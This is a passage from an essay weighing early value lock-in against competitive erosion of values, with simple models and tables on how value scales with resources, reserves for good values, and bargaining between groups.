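The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. A chess program can learn new openings while its goal remains winning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on the same separation between methods and goals, and reloading the original is supposed to catch any system in which the separation fails. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says there are many good reasons to question whether AI systems would keep their values in a separate, stable part. Experience with today's software can't settle this, because its makers usually want it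 to change.

The first half depends on the regime leaving reproduction alone. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that a world government might engineer people to be docile, or sterilise everyone and decide who could have children. It would then control selection. The psychologist asked why rulers would keep billions of docile people when machines could do the work. That's a reasonable question, but the regime could survive even if those people disappeared.

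One participant compared a lasting regime to the body, which has kept its cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. The comparison offers would-be rulers only limited reassurance, because individual bodies get cancer and all of them die. Multicellular life has lasted because there were always other bodies, and those that controlled their cells badly left fewer descendants. A singleton is like a single body with nothing to replace it, which is close to Hanson's worry about rot.

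The psychologist asked for a plausible account of oppression lasting more than a hundred generations, which is about 2,500 years for humans. Biological evolution might eventually undermine a regime, but much too slowly to help anyone who cared about the next thousand years. Emulations could evolve faster because a generation could last only a few days, but a checker could compare every copy with the original to detect changes.

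Outside competitors could end a regime that had nothing to fear from its own people. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet expanding aliens in about a billion years, so he doesn't think its rule could last forever. A civilisation that had spent all that time restraining competition might be at a disadvantage against them, though it could have kept a large defence force without letting its citizens compete. Even if Hanson is right, a billion years is long enough for bad government to be a catastrophe and good government to be well worth having.

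### How fixing values could go wrong

People might succeed in fixing values but choose the wrong ones. Assadi cites John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not completely wear out for thousands of years, and warned that if they started wrong they could return to the right path only by accident. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time. But their constitution also protected slavery, and it took a civil war to end it. An enforcer that could not lose a civil war would have preserved slavery along with the liberal values.

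Designing the next generation could make such mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, parents and governments that chose their successors' values could end moral progress even without a dictator.

Tyranny is the more familiar danger. Bryan Caplan observes on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives.

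Caplan thinks a totalitarian world state could avoid this pattern because it would have no neighbours. In a passage that Assadi quotes, he says its rulers would see no direct evidence of a better way to live. They could not borrow ideas from freer countries, but they would no longer need to, because they could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation could even make them safer, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than allowing only harmless changes, which requires judging each one correctly. People also could not emigrate, which is one of the Cato Institute's arguments against world government.

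This account fits the technical case for durability. If rulers didn't age, there would be none of the successions that softened the Soviet and Chinese regimes, and MacAskill points out that rulers wouldn't need much surveillance if they had designed their citizens never to rebel. He also expects anyone who becomes a world dictator to be unusually likely to have sadistic or psychopathic traits.

That doesn't make tyranny the likely result of world government. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who shares Caplan's fear, put the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at far less than 50 per cent, even if a world government forms. This estimate is a guess, and a chance well below 50 per cent could still be a very large risk to take on purpose.

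If selection and decay would bring down any regime within a few thousand years, then locking in good values could not protect them permanently, and a permanent tyranny would not be possible either.

A third possibility is that the effort achieves very little, as Assadi suspects it would if leaders have little control over history. But leaders could be nearly powerless for most of history and still have great influence when they first divide up space or build the machines that enforce their laws.

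A small reduction in risk can also be worth a lot of effort. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan values a life at $10 million, so exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000. But the same reasoning applies to increases in risk. If a campaign for world government cut the risk of value erosion by one percentage point and raised the risk of an equally bad tyranny by two, it would do more harm than good, however large the stakes.

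### When to act

The threat of erosion is a reason to fix values early, before competition has changed the people who would choose them. But if people wait, moral learning may give them a better understanding of what is worth wanting. Whether to wait depends on how fast reflection improves values compared with how fast competition makes them worse.

A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Let q measure how good the prevailing values are, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that unlimited reflection could reach. Each decade, reflection closes a fraction a of the remaining gap, and competition destroys a fraction e of what is already there:

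change in q per decade = a × (1 − q) − e × q

Waiting improves values as long as q is below a / (a + e), and makes them worse once q is above it.

Suppose q is now 0.5 and reflection closes 2 per cent of the gap each decade. If competition destroys 1 per cent per decade, the limit is 0.67, so people should wait. If it destroys 4 per cent, the limit is 0.33, and q falls with every decade of waiting. But if people can restrain competition so that it destroys only 0.1 per cent, the limit rises to 0.95, although q would take about five centuries to reach 0.8. In the model, restraining competition while leaving values open does much better than fixing them at 0.5, if people can enforce the restraint without creating a tyranny.

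The rates are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, which suggests *a* may be close to zero. MacAskill, in passages Hanson quotes, treats reason, reflection and empathy as the most important ways to improve moral views.

The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. If emulations made selection thousands of times faster, the best moment to act might be just before they arrived. Reflection could speed up too if emulations did it, but humans would still think at their usual pace. People might also miss the deadline without noticing because, according to MacAskill, a group could become impossible to remove well before it had the technology to rule forever. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human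 extinction or AI takeover.

### Keeping options open

In *How to Make the Future Better*, also for Forethought, MacAskill proposes several ways to keep more of the future undecided. He says he hasn't examined them deeply and that some may turn out to be harmful.

He suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space and extraction of its resources. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that claimed enough of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. New treaties could require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed resources there, or could permit such journeys only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks a clause like this might meet little resistance today because the governments involved assume that rapid expansion into space is at least decades away.

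Some of the restrictions could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. This would avoid holding back small projects now, but it might leave little time later. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, the space economy would catch up a little over three years after the restrictions began if it doubled every six months, or in less than seven months if it doubled every month.

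MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued to Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

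Renewal clauses work against lock-in, but they would also weaken a standing rule against growth-only agents. The people voting on renewal might be the ones the rule had failed to restrain. Twenty years is also a long time in an economy that doubles every month, because the economy would double 240 times. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation, which would bring the vote forward if minds ran faster.

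MacAskill's broadest proposal is to slow an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, because an explosion could bring many irreversible decisions within a few years. Governments could require safety tests for AI used in AI research, keep humans involved in decisions, or agree to build only a certain number of power stations or chips each year. Each country would be tempted to cheat, but MacAskill thinks political leaders have their own reasons to fear an economy that doubles every six months. Power stations are also hard to hide, so rivals could monitor each other and renew their limits each year, although software is much easier to improve in secret.

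He recognises that some of these plans could create the danger they are meant to prevent. A single country with a long lead could go slowly without being overtaken, but it might also become powerful enough to rule everyone else. He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies with power balanced between them, a fully global project, or a leading country that divides power among several companies and guards against a takeover.

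## How the argument depends on the way value grows with resources

Whether such dangers are worth accepting depends partly on how bad it would be if good values ended up with only a small part of the universe. MacAskill (2025) writes in *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes his work on lock-in, that humanity could possibly reach about 20 billion galaxies. If competition left the holders of good values with 1 per cent of these, they would still have 200 million. Some people think that 200 million galaxies full of good lives would be a hundredth as good as 20 billion, while others think they would be very nearly as good.

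### How likely lock-in must be to succeed

Suppose open competition leaves good values with a share s of all resources. Let u(s) be the value of that outcome, on a scale where 0 means good values direct nothing and 1 means they direct everything. Suppose also that an attempt at lock-in gives good values everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. The attempt is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so lock-in is better when:

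p > u(s)

If value is *linear*, twice the resources produce twice the value, and u(s) = s. If value is *concave*, each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, as with square roots and tenth roots. The table gives the lowest chance of success that would justify lock-in. All the shares and probabilities here and below are illustrations, not estimates.

| How value grows | If 1% survives competition | If a trillionth survives |
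|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | one in a trillion |
| Square root | 10% | one in a million |
| Tenth root | 63% | 6% |
| Already at a ceiling | out of reach | out of reach, if a trillionth is enough to reach the ceiling |

Someone who gives lock-in a 30 per cent chance of going well should prefer it to the certainty of keeping 1 per cent of resources if value is proportional to resources or to their square root, but not if it is proportional to their tenth root. If only a trillionth would survive competition, they should prefer lock-in in all three cases. Concave value therefore weakens the case for lock-in only if competition leaves a large enough share, and it may not. Under the growth-penalty formula, a group that started with half of all resources and spent half its returns would be down to a trillionth by the time its rivals had grown 10^24-fold.

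Whether a trillionth of the reachable universe is useful depends on what people want. The reachable universe contains about 10^22 stars, so a trillionth of it is ten billion. Even if value grows only as the tenth root of resources, which is an extremely concave curve, one perfect solar system is worth just 0.6 per cent of the maximum. Someone who thinks a wonderful civilisation around a single star would achieve most of what matters should regard ten billion stars as almost as good as all of them, and so has almost no reason to gamble on lock-in.

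MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, define value by much the same test. They compare getting a future for certain with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If, on a particular view, the certain future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future, it has a value of 0.3 on that view. Anyone who would rather have a guaranteed 1 per cent of all resources than an even chance of all or none therefore values that 1 per cent at more than 0.5.

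Nobody knows what s would be, and using an average share can be misleading. Suppose good values are equally likely to keep half of all resources or a trillionth of them. The average share is 25 per cent, which would be worth 0.87 if value grows as the tenth root of resources. But the two possible outcomes are worth 0.93 and 0.06, so the average value is about 0.5.

If competition leaves good values with either everything or nothing, how value grows with resources makes no difference. Greenblatt's rough figures for growth-only agents in space describe such a case. On those figures, lock-in would need more than an 80 per cent chance of success, whether value was linear or concave in resources.

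### Reasons for and against linear value

The argument for linear value is that a good life in one galaxy seems no less good when another galaxy is full of good lives, so the value of the whole should be the sum of the values of its parts. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would then be only one 20-billionth as good as the best feasible future, if nobody put the other galaxies to especially good use.

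The problem with linear value is that it can favour a gamble with a tiny chance of success over a guaranteed good outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is linear, the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10^17. Early lock-in can be the same kind of gamble. If competition would leave good values with 1 per cent of resources, linear value makes it worth trying a lock-in that has a 98 per cent chance of achieving nothing. People who find this absurd have some reason to doubt that value is linear. They could also accept linear value but adopt a separate moral rule against taking such gambles.

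*Bounded* value, which has a ceiling, can avoid this result, but much depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to all the value in the universe, and distant aliens account for most of that value, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is practically a straight line. Suppose aliens have already produced a million times as much good as humanity ever could. Even if value grew as the tenth root of resources, using 1 per cent of humanity's resources would then add almost exactly a hundredth as much value as using all of them, and the threshold for lock-in would fall from 63 per cent back to 1 per cent.

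A ceiling therefore makes a practical difference only if it applies to the value humanity adds and is low enough for humanity to get near it. Oddly, someone with such a view could also prefer an option that is no more likely than the alternative to reach any given level of total value in the universe, and less likely to reach some levels.

A bounded view also needs a way to combine good things with bad ones. One method is to total the good and the bad separately and apply a limit to each before combining them. Suppose that one flourishing solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on good, and that the limit on bad works in the same way. If a civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to something terrible, that is a whole solar system's worth of terrible things, enough to cancel more than half the value of everything else. The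 same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

Under this method, what the rivals do with their share can matter more than how large it is. The future could be terrible even if those with good values kept 99 per cent of all resources, because the other 1 per cent could be used to create suffering.

The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first, and apply the ceiling only to what is left. This makes a mostly good future fairly easy to achieve. But if a million galaxies of terrible lives exactly cancelled out some larger number of galaxies of good ones, adding one pleasant civilisation around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into one close to the best possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse rightly find that strange.

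They call a moral view *easygoing* if many likely futures come close to the best possible one, and *fussy*, or demanding, if very few do. They conclude that most plausible views are demanding, including linear ones and bounded ones that count good and bad separately. The only clearly easygoing views they find are those with a low ceiling on humanity's net contribution. They consider these unlikely, and warn that some might favour extinction, because a tiny chance of a horrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

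This is a useful survey of the options, but it doesn't quite refute easygoing views. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject those views mainly for their strange implications, and the 0.001 per cent gamble is at least as strange. They also describe how even linear value could have diminishing returns in practice. If physics allowed someone to create infinite value, a person with linear values might care mostly about the chance of succeeding. A civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each extra galaxy would add less to that chance. They leave the idea for others to investigate.

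### What else moves the threshold

So far, a failed lock-in has been worth nothing. If failure means a permanent tyranny, it could be much worse than nothing. Suppose a bad lock-in is worth −d. Lock-in is then better when:

p > (u(s) + d) ÷ (1 + d)

These are the thresholds when competition would leave good values with 1 per cent.

| Value of a bad lock-in | Linear | Square root | Tenth root |
|---|---|---|---|
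| 0 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| −0.1 | 10% | 18% | 66% |
| −1 | 50.5% | 55% | 82% |
| −10 | 91% | 92% | 97% |

A value of −1 means that a bad lock-in is as bad as a good one is good. In that case, the danger of tyranny matters more than the shape of the curve. Lock-in would need at least an even chance of going well, even if competition would leave good values with nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone who favours early lock-in on the grounds that value grows linearly with resources, because a tyranny over the whole universe would then be enormously bad too.

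An attempt at lock-in could also achieve nothing and leave competition to continue. That would waste only effort, so p should be read as the chance that good values win if some set of values is locked in. If d is 1 and value grows as the tenth root of resources, a good lock-in would have to be about 4.4 times as likely as a bad one to justify the attempt.

Competition can also do harm. If the suffering that Carlsmith fears in a growth-only world were worth −1, the same as a tyranny, the tenth-root threshold would fall from 82 per cent to 32 per cent. Anyone who assumes that lock-in could be terrible but competition merely disappointing has therefore decided much of the answer in advance.

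The surviving share, s, also measures replacement much better than change from within. A displaced group may keep a little territory, but if a whole population's values change, there may be nobody left with the old ones. In that case s is zero, and for every value curve that starts at zero, however concave, any chance of a good lock-in is better than none if failure does no further harm.

Some people wouldn't count this as a total loss. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one participant argued that self-modification, redesigned descendants and evolutionary pressure on beliefs would make future humans very different from us, so we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that this touches on the difference between "humanity forever" views and views more open to changes in values. Hanson holds the second kind of view, up to a point, so he would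 still see a good deal of value in a population with modestly changed values.

How much credit a partly good future deserves depends on how its parts combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors have scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. On this model, if competition eliminated nearly all joy, the future might lose almost all its value even if knowledge, freedom and beauty survived everywhere.

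The same model also makes early lock-in less attractive. People who fixed values now would have to get every factor right. With five independent questions and an 80 per cent chance of answering each correctly, they would have a 33 per cent chance of answering all five correctly. On a demanding view, a small surviving share is worth almost nothing, but a slightly mistaken lock-in may also be worth very little.

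Linear value has a similar problem, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. If an early lock-in had a 30 per cent chance of success but would use resources only a tenth as well as possible, its expected value would be 3 per cent of the maximum. If competition left 5 per cent of resources to people who had gone on learning and used them perfectly, that would be worth 5 per cent of the maximum. If value is concave, using resources badly matters less, because a civilisation can partly make up for it by using a lot of them.

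The past also matters on some bounded views, because the ceiling applies to everything humanity ever achieves, including good lives from before the erosion began. Suppose those lives were worth as much as 1 per cent of all resources would be. On the tenth root, the value achieved so far is already 0.63. Competition that left another 1 per cent would raise the total to 0.68, and a successful lock-in would raise it to 1. The threshold falls from 63 per cent to about 12, because the value of the first 1 per cent of resources, by far the most valuable on this curve, has already been achieved. But lock-in now has only 0.37 to gain, so people should accept less risk of tyranny to get it. If the past had already reached the ceiling, the only gain from lock-in would be protection against future harm.

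### Reserving a share for good values

If value is strongly concave in resources, a small share of the resources is enough to achieve most of what good values could achieve with all of them. People who believe this have little reason to seek control of everything and could instead try to protect a small share very reliably.

Suppose a rule that reserves 1 per cent of all resources for good values has a 90 per cent chance of holding, while a full lock-in has a 30 per cent chance of success. Without either, competition would leave good values with a trillionth of all resources. Suppose also that the outcome is worth nothing if the chosen option fails.

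| Policy | Linear | Square root | Tenth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | a trillionth | a millionth | 0.06 |
| Reserve of 1%, 90% likely to hold | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Full lock-in, 30% likely to succeed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If value grows as the tenth root of resources, the reserve is nearly twice as good as full lock-in. If value grows linearly, the reserve is about 33 times worse, and it would have to cover more than a third of all resources to do better than lock-in. The square root isn't concave enough to make the reserve better. With these numbers, the reserve becomes better than lock-in somewhere between the fourth root and the fifth.

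A bigger reserve isn't always better. If value grows as the tenth root of resources, doubling the reserve from 1 to 2 per cent raises its value from 0.63 to 0.68, provided it holds. Doubling is worthwhile only if it lowers the reserve's chance of holding by less than about six percentage points. People with concave values should therefore ask for a modest share if this makes others more willing to respect it.

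The reserve is useful only if competition would otherwise leave good values with much less than 1 per cent of resources. It could do harm if the rule required a powerful enforcer who might later abuse that power.

Rivals would also have to leave the reserve alone for an extremely long time. The machine-enforced treaties that Forethought describes might protect it without a world government, if they worked. But they would still lock in ownership of the reserve, even though they wouldn't fix anyone's values outside it. The reserve would also need some protection against change from within, or it might long outlast the values it was meant to preserve.

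### Trade between people with different views

People who disagree completely about what is good could still agree to a reserve. Suppose one group values outcomes by the tenth root of its share of all resources, another values them in proportion to its share, and each has an even chance of winning everything in a fight. Fighting then has an expected value of 0.5 for each group. The first group would be just as satisfied with a guaranteed share of about a thousandth, because the tenth root of 1/1,024 is 0.5. If it gets 1 per cent, it scores 0.63 and the second group scores 0.99, so both do better than they would by fighting.

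Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives a larger-scale version. People with ordinary ideas of utopia could take the Milky Way, and people who want as much happiness as possible could take all the other galaxies. The first group would get nearly everything it wanted, and the second would give up one galaxy in 20 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try to give those with easily satisfied views the small shares they need, since the others would give up so little.

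*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. If they fight for complete control and each side is equally likely to win, each has an expected score of 50 points out of 100. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects. Each side might then get a guaranteed 60 points.

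In Tomasik's account, each side's chance of winning a fight determines how good a deal it can get. He warns that a small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle too early for too little. Holders of good values in an eroding world, by contrast, expect to shrink, so they should try to settle while they still have something to bargain with. Their rivals can see this too and may prefer to wait, but a rival with linear values and a 98 per cent chance of eventually winning everything would still do better to accept 99 per cent now.

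Even growth-only agents, who have no reason to agree to slow down, might accept a reserve, because they would give up a little territory in return for a better chance of growing everywhere else. The harder problem is making them keep the agreement once they are strong enough to break it.

Two groups with different linear values usually have much less to gain from trade. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each expects 0.5 from a fight and gets 0.5 from an equal split, so the split helps only by avoiding the damage of the fight. They could do better if the same resources could serve both aims. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might jointly create beings who are blissful and wise. But if each group wants one specific arrangement of matter, an arrangement that mixes the two may be nearly worthless to both.

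With increasing returns, agents may prefer to fight rather than split resources. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. A 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe is then worth twice as much to this person as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find the underlying view very implausible, partly because it could justify accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster.

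Great wealth could make trade harder by changing what people want at the margin. Someone who already has a perfect home and life may start to care about whatever they can always have more of. That could be happy beings, but it could also be copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal. Many people might be content with the modest things they currently want if they divide up the future now, but the same people may have linear preferences and be impossible to satisfy if they wait until they are immensely rich.

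Distance is another reason to make a deal early. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Delegates sent as signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. There might be time for 10,000 rounds before the galaxies drifted too far apart, but a galaxy that broke the agreement could destroy any inspectors. He thinks it would be easier to divide space before the first ships leave, or to send every ship with the same agreed mixture of values.

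Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats. If good and bad count equally, the future loses about two percentage points of its value. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future becomes worse than nothing. A reserve could make this danger worse, since everyone could see from it exactly what its owners cared about.

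### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Most people who think about this will be unsure whether value is linear or concave in resources. Suppose someone gives equal credence to linear value and the tenth root, and treats a score of 1 as equally important on both. The 1 per cent reserve then scores 0.29 on average, almost the same as the full lock-in's 0.30. The reserve would score higher if this person gave the tenth root at least 53 per cent credence. If lock-in also carried a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny worth −1, its score would fall to 0.2, and the reserve would need only 35 per cent credence in the tenth root to score higher.

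The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a score of 1 is equally important on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this assumption is arbitrary, and give a good example of how it can go wrong. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within humanity's possible reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On linear value, the best possible future had become a billion times better. But if its score stays fixed at 1, the value of anything of ordinary size shrinks to a billionth of what it was. Linear value would then have almost no influence on decisions about such things, merely because the universe turned out to be bigger.

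They use two options to compare several ways of putting different views on a common scale. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of a utopia limited to the solar system, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They divide credence among three views: that value has no upper or lower limit, that it has both, and that it has only an upper limit.

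If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1 on every view, the safe option wins easily. The ambitious option scores far below extinction, because dystopia scores so badly on the view that puts no limit on how bad things can get. If each view is instead scaled according to how widely its values are spread across possible futures, the safe option wins only narrowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try matching the scales where the views seem to agree, for example on how bad a given amount of suffering is. The ambitious option then wins by a wide margin.

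Attempting full lock-in is much like the ambitious option, and keeping a reserve is much like the safe one, so the choice may depend on how much influence unbounded views should have relative to bounded ones, which philosophers haven't settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively think that unbounded views should have more influence when every option is better than extinction, which favours attempting full lock-in. But early lock-in doesn't meet that condition if it carries a real risk of tyranny. They also mention the reply that people with unbounded values should want most of their influence in possible worlds where they could create far more value than in this one, which would leave them with very little influence here.

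However, people may be able to combine the two policies. Suppose they first establish the 1 per cent reserve and then attempt a good lock-in of everything else, with the same 30 per cent chance of success. If the reserve has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a failed attempt, the combination scores about 0.31 on linear value and 0.70 on the tenth root, better than either policy alone on both views. On the tenth root, it beats the reserve alone as long as the reserve has at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving a failure. That may be hard to achieve, because the most likely way for a lock-in to fail badly is for someone with bad values to gain control of everything, including the machines that protect the reserve.
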